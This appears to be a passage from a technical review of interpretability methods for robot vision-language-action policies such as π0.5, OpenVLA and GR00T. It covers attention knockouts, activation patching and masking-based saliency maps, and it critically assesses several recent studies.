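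On LIBERO-10, cutting π0.5's attention to images around its most sensitive layer reduced success to 4 per cent. Attention between actions and images is strongest at layer 14, close to the layer where the cut reduces success most, so the weights were a good guide to where the cut would do the most damage. In OpenVLA, cuts at several places reduced success to zero, which suggests that the information it needs is spread over more layers than in π0.5.

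### Text that has already read the image

OpenVLA must use more than the instruction, because it still completes up to 44 per cent of the Spatial tasks when its action tokens can't attend to the image, and the instruction alone isn't enough to pick up a bowl in an unknown position. So the table doesn't simply show that π0.5 acts on the image and OpenVLA on the instruction.

Information from the image reaches those action tokens through the prompt, which has absorbed it in earlier layers. When Shi and colleagues also stopped the prompt from reading the image, success fell to 0 per cent in every suite, which supports this explanation.

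The "actions to all text tokens" cut removes the instruction, the fixed question and the visual information stored in both, and none of the cuts to OpenVLA separates these three. The 0 per cent result for this cut therefore doesn't measure how much OpenVLA relies on language.

Other experiments have found the same flow of information. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) transplanted internal vectors between runs of three robot policies. In the deeper layers, the target object's location appeared at text positions, and in π0.5 it also appeared at image positions, which can attend to the instruction. The vectors came from the start of an episode, when both objects were in view, so the results may not show what happens during grasping.

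Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) tested a model that answers questions about pictures in *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* When the model answered immediately, blocking attention from the answer to the image made no observable difference, but blocking attention from the question to the image reduced accuracy. When it reasoned in writing before answering, the answer depended on direct access to the image until the model had written down the details it needed.

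### Removing more and scoring higher

Two results for π0.5 on LIBERO-10 seem contradictory. The policy fails every episode when images and text can't attend to each other, but succeeds in 71.5 per cent of episodes when the action tokens also can't attend to the text.

The instruction can reach the action tokens directly or through image tokens that have attended to it. With both routes blocked, the policy receives no information from the instruction. It can still do most of LIBERO-10, presumably because the objects on the table indicate the task. On the Goal suite, where many instructions involve the same few objects, such as putting a bowl on the stove or on the cabinet, it scores 10.5 per cent, about what it would get by performing the same one of the ten tasks every time.

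So the 0 per cent cannot mean that π0.5 needs images and text to exchange information in order to do these tasks. It seems more likely that the text causes the failures. In training, the action tokens always read instruction vectors that already contained image information. After the first cut, they receive vectors unlike any they read in training, and these may steer the arm wrongly unless the second cut blocks them too. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) calls this "spoofing" and distinguishes it from the harm of losing information. It recommends replacing the removed part with whichever constant does the least damage, which reduces spoofing but may not eliminate it.

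A researcher could test this explanation with a transplant, keeping images and text apart but giving the action tokens the instruction vectors from a normal run. If success recovered, the unfamiliar text would have caused the failures. Shi and colleagues leave such transplants to future work. They describe a knockout as a test of whether a route is necessary under one particular intervention, and warn against equating the failures it causes with those a robot would have in unfamiliar surroundings.

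The start marker raises a similar problem. Blocking only the two markers lowers π0.5's score on LIBERO-10 by 36 points, much more than blocking the instruction does. The markers may have collected useful information from the image and the words, or the policy may suffer because the softmax has to move a large share of its attention elsewhere. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) uses a version of knockout that always leaves the first token available, to keep the model working in a reasonable range. Blocking only the instruction words similarly leaves π0.5's markers available, and it gives a fairer estimate of how much the policy relies on direct access to the instruction.

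### A route that matters only when the object moves

Even that estimate is misleading outside familiar scenes. In those scenes, cutting π0.5's direct access to the instruction looks harmless because the object is always where it was in training. Zhang and colleagues moved the objects to show what this direct access does.

They took five tasks from the Object suite, swapped the requested object with another and recorded where the gripper first closed. They then blocked each of the instruction's two routes. One cut stops the image tokens from attending to the instruction, and the other stops the action tokens. The table gives counts out of 200 episodes.

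| Route blocked | Closed on the moved object | Closed at its old place | Task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 119 | 15 |
| Instruction to images | 0 | 112 | 5 |
| Instruction to actions | 64 | 61 | 81 |
| Both | 4 | 86 | 8 |

The count of times the gripper closed on the moved object is conservative. It leaves out two tasks in which the object had moved to a place where the policy had learned to reach for something else, so the number of completed tasks can be higher than this count.

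When the object has been moved, image tokens that carry information from the instruction guide the arm to it, while the instruction's direct route draws the arm back to where the object used to be. In the original scenes, both routes lead to the same place, and the policy reached the object in 199 of 200 episodes with the direct route blocked.

An attention map would not have revealed this. The tokens for the object's name attended to the moved object at 6.4 times the image average, yet the arm usually went elsewhere. Blocking the direct route more than doubled the number of correct reaches, but the action tokens' attention to the moved object rose by only about 4 per cent in the median episode.

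Zhang and colleagues also checked that each block worked as intended. When they blocked the direct route, replacing the instruction's keys and values with other numbers left the movements exactly the same. When they blocked the route through the images, shuffling the words of the instruction left the image tokens unchanged. Without such checks, a leak in the mask could be mistaken for a second route in the network.

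The researchers then swapped the instruction on the direct route instead of cutting the route. In one task, the robot had to pick up orange juice, and they blocked the image tokens from attending to any instruction. When the action tokens attended to the instruction for another object, the gripper closed at that object's old place in all 50 episodes, compared with 30 when they attended to no instruction. The direct route therefore carries a remembered location, which cutting the route alone could not have shown.

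The finding also suggested a repair that needs no further training. At each step of generating a movement, the researchers compared the network's prediction with and without each route, then strengthened the effect of the route through the images and subtracted the effect of the direct one. Over all ten Object tasks with moved objects, this raised success from 16.6 to 40.8 per cent. In these tests, attention weights predicted where the repair would work. It did nothing useful for π0, an earlier model whose name tokens don't follow a moved object. Among five objects compared within π0.5, it failed for the barbecue sauce, the one whose name did not attract attention to it.

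### Which changes to an instruction matter

Shi and colleagues tested language more directly by naming a different object in seven LIBERO-10 instructions.

| Original target | New target | Success with original | Success after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato sauce | Ketchup | 55% | 60% |
| Butter | Milk | 100% | 90% |
| Moka pot | Frying pan | 75% | 30% |
| Black bowl | White bottle | 90% | 30% |
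| White mug, yellow and white mug | Red mug, yellow mug | 80% | 70% |
| Book | Mug | 90% | 30% |
| White mug | Red mug | 75% | 100% |

They conclude that language has a limited influence and that the policy often stays with the task it associates with the scene. This reading assumes that success after the edit means completing the original task. If so, the four small changes show the policy ignoring a new request. The three large drops are ambiguous, because the robot would fail whether it reached for the frying pan or hesitated. Recording where the gripper closed, as Zhang and colleagues did, would distinguish these cases.

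In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (October 2026), Wulff and Cangelosi tested more kinds of change, comparing π0.5 with GR00T N1.7, a policy from NVIDIA. They took 10,000 moments from recorded LIBERO-10 demonstrations and altered the instruction in five ways: substituting a synonym, a more general word (such as "fruit" for "apple"), the opposite direction ("left" for "right"), or an object that appears in no scene (such as a trombone), or removing the instruction entirely.

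They then used activation patching, which runs the policy on the altered instruction but replaces the vector at one layer with the vector from the original instruction. If the predicted movement changes a lot relative to the recorded demonstration, that layer carries information that matters. Activation patching takes a separate run for every layer, so they first used attribution patching, which estimates all the effects at once from gradients.

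Reversing the direction in an instruction had the largest effects, and leaving the instruction empty also had strong effects. Using synonyms, using more general words, or naming an object that wasn't in the scene had little effect. In GR00T, naming an absent object had about as little effect as using a synonym.

The last result is hard to reconcile with the drop from 90 to 30 per cent when "mug" replaced "book", but the two studies measure different things. Wulff and Cangelosi average the error over individual moments, and in many of these the arm is already on its way and the picture is enough to continue. A wrong choice in just a few moments can make a rollout fail.

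### Layers that are allowed to read

In π0.5, the effects were strongest in the first layers, around layer 6, and after layer 12. In GR00T, they were concentrated in the first ten of 32 layers and rose and fell in a regular pattern.

GR00T's action module alternates between cross-attention layers, which read the vision-language model's output, and self-attention layers, in which the action tokens exchange information. A mask allows only every fourth layer, starting from layer 0, to read text. Wulff and Cangelosi found a spike at layer 5, just after layer 4 reads text, and suggest that the mask causes it.

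This schedule limits what layer-by-layer results can show. Blocking text at layer 6 of GR00T would change nothing because that layer never reads text, and its attention to words would be zero whatever the policy had learned. In π0.5, action tokens can read text in every layer, so a layer that appears to ignore text is better evidence about the effects of training. Wulff and Cangelosi still treat the link between design and results as a hypothesis, since the two policies differ in many other ways.

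Attribution patching, which takes less compute than activation patching, also worked for only one policy. The correlation between the two methods was 0.95 in GR00T but 0.09 in π0.5, where attribution patching gave the wrong sign for reversed directions. The layer-by-layer results for π0.5 are therefore much less certain than those for GR00T, especially for the kind of change that seemed to matter most.

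In both policies, some late layers had effects of the opposite sign to the early ones. Wulff and Cangelosi suggest that later parts of the network partly repair earlier damage, as researchers have seen in language models. If so, blocking one layer will understate how much the network normally uses it.

The researchers also point out that their score compares every prediction with the original demonstration. If the instruction changes from the left plate to the right one, a policy that correctly moves toward the right plate gets a larger error than one that ignores the change. A large effect therefore shows that the words influence the predicted movement, but not that the policy understands them. The instructions in LIBERO are also short and formulaic, and the scenes often reveal the task, so the researchers expect their results to understate how much language matters elsewhere. They propose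 running the altered instructions on a moving robot, or comparing the predictions with demonstrations of the altered task.

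## Attention and token norms compared with masking the image

Blocking a connection shows whether a policy depends on it. To find which parts of the image the policy depends on, researchers can hide parts of the image and measure how much the robot's action changes. *Embodied Interpretability* (Zhang et al.) does this with π0.5 and compares the resulting map with two that need almost no extra computation, one made from attention weights and the other from the norms of the image token vectors.

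The policy received further training on 18 simulated tasks, such as closing a jar or opening a drawer, and was tested on those and on 23 new ones. It takes one image each from a front, an overhead and a wrist camera. Each image is divided into 16 × 16 tokens, giving 768 image tokens to score. The policy succeeded in 59 per cent of trials on the training tasks and 24 per cent on the new ones.

### Scoring a region by hiding it

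The researchers call their measure the Interventional Significance Score. For one moment in an episode, the procedure is:

1. Run the policy on the untouched images and record its action, $a^*$.
2. Lay a 7 × 7 grid over the image and choose at random which cells to keep, each with probability $p=0.3$.
3. Replace the other cells with a blurred copy of the image.
4. Run the policy again and square the distance between the new action and $a^*$.
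5. Add that number to the score of every region the mask hid.
6. Repeat with $N=100$ masks, and divide each total by 70, the number of times a region is hidden on average.

$$\text{score}_i=\frac{1}{N(1-p)}\sum_{k=1}^{N}(1-m_{k,i})\,\lVert \hat a_k-a^*\rVert^2$$

Here $m_{k,i}$ is 1 if mask $k$ keeps region $i$ and 0 if it hides the region, and $\hat a_k$ is the action under that mask. To save time, the researchers score only some of the time steps and interpolate between them.

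A small case with four regions, four masks and $p=0.5$ shows how the averaging works:

| Regions hidden | Squared change in action |
|---|---|
| Gripper and jar | 0.50 |
| Gripper and wall | 0.30 |
| Jar and table | 0.22 |
| Wall and table | 0.02 |

Dividing each total by 4 × 0.5 = 2 gives scores of (0.50 + 0.30)/2 = 0.40 for the gripper, 0.36 for the jar, 0.16 for the wall and 0.12 for the table. The wall outranks the table only because one mask hid it together with the gripper. Such coincidences average out over many masks.

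Hiding several regions at once helps when two of them carry the same information. If the front and overhead cameras both show the jar, hiding either view alone may change nothing, and both would look unimportant. When each mask hides 70 per cent of the image, many masks hide the jar in both views.

The score has a floor, however. A region that makes no difference gets the average change over all masks, not zero, because other regions are hidden at the same time. Zhang and colleagues point out that this doesn't affect the ranking of regions. It does affect any comparison that uses the scores themselves. For example, if only the first of four regions matters in one map and only the second matters in another, the maps could be (3, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 3, 0, 0), with a cosine similarity of 0. Adding a floor of 10 to every score raises the similarity to 0.98, although the region that matters still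 differs between the maps.

Squared distance is a proxy for a more general measure, the divergence between the policy's distributions over actions with and without the region. The two are proportional if the distribution is a bell curve of fixed width around one action. They are not proportional when there are two good ways to reach a jar, such as left or right around an obstacle, and the researchers list this as a limitation. π0.5 also builds each action from random noise, so two runs on the same image can differ unless both start from the same noise. The printed algorithm has no step that keeps the noise the same.

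Anyone repeating the method will have to check the published code for other details. One table lists 0.3 as the "mask ratio", but the algorithm and the appendix define it as the probability of keeping a cell. The formal definition replaces a token with the average token from the training data, but the algorithm blurs the image. The appendix gives the blur a standard deviation of 0.25, which would leave the image practically unchanged if the unit is pixels.

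### How the attention and norm maps were made

The comparison means something different because, according to the appendix, the attention map comes from the last block of SigLIP rather than from the action tokens. SigLIP is the vision encoder that turns each picture into tokens before the language model combines them with the instruction. Zhang and colleagues averaged the encoder's attention over its heads and scored each patch by the total attention it received from all the image patches.

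The encoder receives no words and produces no actions, so its attention map for a given scene will be the same whether the instruction is to close the jar or to open the drawer, even if the robot reaches in opposite directions. A poor result for this map is therefore unsurprising, and it is weak evidence about the attention from action tokens to image patches that Shi and colleagues measured in the same model. According to the appendix, the last block was chosen because it captures features aligned with the instruction. At most, that can be true of what the encoder learned in training.

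The norm map is the length of each token's vector as it leaves the same encoder. It resembles the weight-times-norm measure in name only, because it involves no query, no attention weight and no value or output matrices. For example:

| Token | Length leaving the encoder | Length after the matrices | Weight from an action token | Weight × length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | 10 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
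| Jar lid | 4 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

The norm map ranks the wall first, while weight times norm scores the jar lid thirty times higher than the wall. If the next network normalises its inputs before it computes keys and values, as many transformers do, a token's original norm may hardly matter. The poor result for token norms applies to the shortcut of using norms alone. It isn't evidence against weight times norm, which nobody computed here.

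### Changing the background and watching both map and action

To judge the three maps, the researchers altered only the background in 1,000 episodes. They warped it, added texture, or replaced random patches of it with the blurred copy. For each episode they measured the change in the map with cosine similarity and the change in the action with squared distance. If a map follows what the policy relies on, the two changes should be positively correlated. The table gives the correlations.

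| Map | Warping | Hidden patches | Texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking score | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Attention | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| Token norm | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.40 |

The paper lists the three alterations in two different orders. The table uses the order in the chart's caption, which is consistent with a separate value of 0.79 for warping on the new tasks.

The order of the maps is the same in every column. But the masking score had an advantage, because it is an average of action changes and the test judged it by action changes. The other two maps come from a stage before the action exists. At a moment when the policy is sensitive, such as just before a grasp, almost any disturbance moves the action a lot, and the masking map registers this directly. The "hidden patches" test even reuses the recipe that builds the score, with the same grid and the same $p$. (If the columns are in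 the right order, the masking score did worst there, so sharing the recipe can't be the main source of its lead.)

All three correlations are probably inflated because some episodes show more background than others. With more background, the same alteration changes more pixels, which would move both the map and the action further even if the map did not explain the action. This could be why an attention map that contains no trace of the instruction still reaches 0.64. Testing a map of random numbers tied to the pixels, or comparing only episodes with equal amounts of background, would show how much of each correlation remains without this effect.

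For the stability test, the researchers added noise to the background of the 200 episodes in which noise had moved the action least, and compared the maps before and after. The cosine similarity was 0.995 for the masking score, 0.959 for attention and 0.999 for token norm. The floor described above would push the masking score's similarity towards 1 whatever the policy was doing. The reported change in action is stranger. It was 0.002 for the masking score and attention but 0.011 for token norm, although all three maps describe the same policy and the change should not depend on the map if the noisy images are the same.

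A fairer comparison would hide the same number of each map's highest-ranked regions while the robot is working and count the failures. The result would still depend on how the regions were hidden. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, ran this kind of test on a classifier of breast scans. When they blacked out patches in the order given by any of six maps, the classifier lost confidence about as fast as when they used a random order. When they blocked attention to the patches instead, every map clearly beat random order. The ranking of the two best maps also depended on the method. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) likewise found that tests based on blurring or deleting pixels often fail to separate valid maps from random ones.

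### The background share and task success

The second measure, the Nuisance Mass Ratio, condenses a map into one number. The simulator sorts every part of the image into three classes: the robot's arm and gripper; the task's objects and the surfaces that support them; and nuisance, meaning walls, reflections and unrelated objects. The ratio is the share of the top-scored tokens that lie on nuisance regions. With 768 tokens and a cut-off of 10 per cent, the top group has 77 tokens. If 15 of them lie on nuisance regions, the ratio is 0.19.

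Zhang and colleagues computed this ratio for all 41 tasks, using five random seeds and 25 trials per seed, and compared it with the success rate. The correlation was −0.77, so the ratio accounts for about 59 per cent of the variation in success. The policy failed more often on tasks where it reacted more to the background.

That figure is impressive for a measure computed without using the robot's success or failure. I expect some of it to survive a stricter test, but the number would probably be smaller. The researchers tried cut-offs of 1, 5, 10, 15 and 20 per cent and reported the best result as the headline, although they say the extremes were only slightly weaker. Success also hardly varies between seeds, and 13 of the 18 familiar tasks had exactly the same success rate every time, so the 205 points are closer to 41 independent observations.

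The correlation also pools familiar and new tasks. The policy does better on familiar tasks and may well react less to the background there, and that difference alone would produce a negative correlation. The ratio can predict which new tasks will fail only if it correlates with success among the new tasks alone. Success rates on the new tasks vary enough to test this, since the policy took a USB stick out of a computer in 98 per cent of trials and never got an umbrella into its stand. The ratio also can't catch every failure. The policy scored 0 on three of the tasks it had trained on, including putting a ring on a peg, and a robot can watch the peg closely and still miss it.

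The ratio also needs a baseline. A random map would place top tokens on nuisance regions in proportion to their share of the image, so tasks with large objects would get a low ratio even from a random map, and large objects may also be easier to handle. At one moment in the jar task, with noise added, the ratio was 0.09 for the wrist camera, 0.29 for the front camera and 0.35 for the overhead camera. A camera a few centimetres from the gripper shows less background. Dividing the ratio by the background's share of the image would separate the map's focus from the amount of background in view.

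Zhang and colleagues tested one policy, π0.5, one step at a time, and it carries no memory between decisions. The method would need changing for an agent with memory. If the audio-visual navigator's view were blurred for only one step, its vision encoder would still hold the previous frames, so a small change in action could mean either that the agent doesn't use vision or that it is relying on what it saw earlier. Blurring every frame since the sound stopped would distinguish the two.

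### Action attention against human judgement

In September, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) published the comparison that the SigLIP baseline left out. In *ActGaze*, they used π0.5 on a real robot for four tasks that need millimetre precision, such as pushing a drainage hose into an opening 0.4 mm wider than the hose. Their attention map does come from the action tokens. Four annotators marked the region that mattered at each stage, in 200 frames per camera view, and the researchers measured how much of each map fell inside that region.

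| Map | Share inside the marked regions |
|---|---|
| Action attention, original policy | 16.3% |
| Map learned from masking | 40.3% |
| Action attention after further training | 35.7% |

This method blurs one small block of the image at a time and measures how much the policy's error against the demonstrated action rises, with the random noise held fixed. Blurring a distraction that was pulling the arm off course would therefore lower the error, whereas Zhang and colleagues' Interventional Significance Score would count the distraction as important. A small network then learns to predict the error-based scores from the unblurred image.

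Human marks test whether a map is plausible, but a plausible map may not be faithful, because a policy could depend on a patch that no annotator would choose. Zhu and colleagues got better evidence by training the policy further so that its action attention moved towards the learned map. Success rose from 154 to 183 out of 200 trials. A map trained without the masking scores was nearly uniform, and when they moved attention towards it, the policy succeeded in 15 out of 40 trials on two of the tasks, compared with 37 for the map trained with those scores. So in π0.5 the distribution of action attention can make behaviour much better or worse, though the training also changed other parts of the network.

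Retraining did not improve the success rate under strong lighting, where the original and retrained policies each succeeded in 11 of 20 trials. Zhu and colleagues describe their masking scores as estimates of relevance rather than strong causal effects, because blurred images are unfamiliar to the policy and the scores reflect any biases in the original policy.

### What attention gives for one run of the policy

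In Zhang and colleagues' setup, one run of π0.5 takes 0.079 seconds, and a masking map with 100 masks takes 5.18 seconds, about 66 times as long. Their robot makes a new decision every 0.4 seconds, so the map would arrive 13 decisions late. Using 50 masks would halve the delay, but the map would still be far too slow to keep up with the robot. Hiding each of the 768 tokens separately would take 768 runs per decision. The researchers recommend their method for analysis after the fact, where the computing time is modest. Mapping all 50 decisions in a 20-second episode would take a little over four minutes.

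Attention is available while the robot moves, and some methods use it then. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DTP*, mark the image tokens that the instruction attends to most, then remove any token outside that region that receives too much attention from the action being generated. On four tasks with a simulated arm, average success rose from 29.2 to 37.5 per cent for one policy, from 6.2 to 11.5 for another and from 68.7 to 74.0 for a third. These rates are consistent with 24 trials per task, in which case each gain is only five to eight extra successes in 96, and any one of them could be due to chance. The gains are supported, however, by the finding that more attention on irrelevant regions went with lower success in every model they tested, as Zhang and colleagues found with masking. *Look Where It Matters* (2026) uses attention from all 18 layers of the action network, combined by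 rollout, to choose which part of the image to enlarge.

These uses only require the map to be right often enough that acting on it helps, which can be checked with success rates. It is riskier to read the map as a sign that the policy is about to get something right. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models* (Mann, Saravanan and colleagues, 2026) tested three models that answer questions about pictures, including PaliGemma, the model π0.5 is built on. Over 3,090 cases, the correlation between how concentrated the attention was and whether the answer was correct was 0.001. Yet masking the top 30 per cent of patches lowered accuracy by 8 to 11 points, so the models did rely on the information in those patches.

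Attention weights also may not reflect a change in which parts of the image affect the action. *STAR* (2026) steers a policy's internal vectors using the robot's own state. After steering, gradient maps, which estimate how much each pixel affects the action, were more concentrated on the task's objects, but attention did not visibly shift.

Computing gradients takes about one extra backward pass through the network, and Zhang and colleagues hope to replace their random masks with a gradient estimate. π0.5 is a difficult model to try this on, because Wulff and Cangelosi's gradient estimates for altered instructions hardly matched the results of the real interventions on that model. The estimates may be more accurate for images than for words, but researchers would need to check gradient maps against a few hundred full masking maps from the same policy before relying on them.
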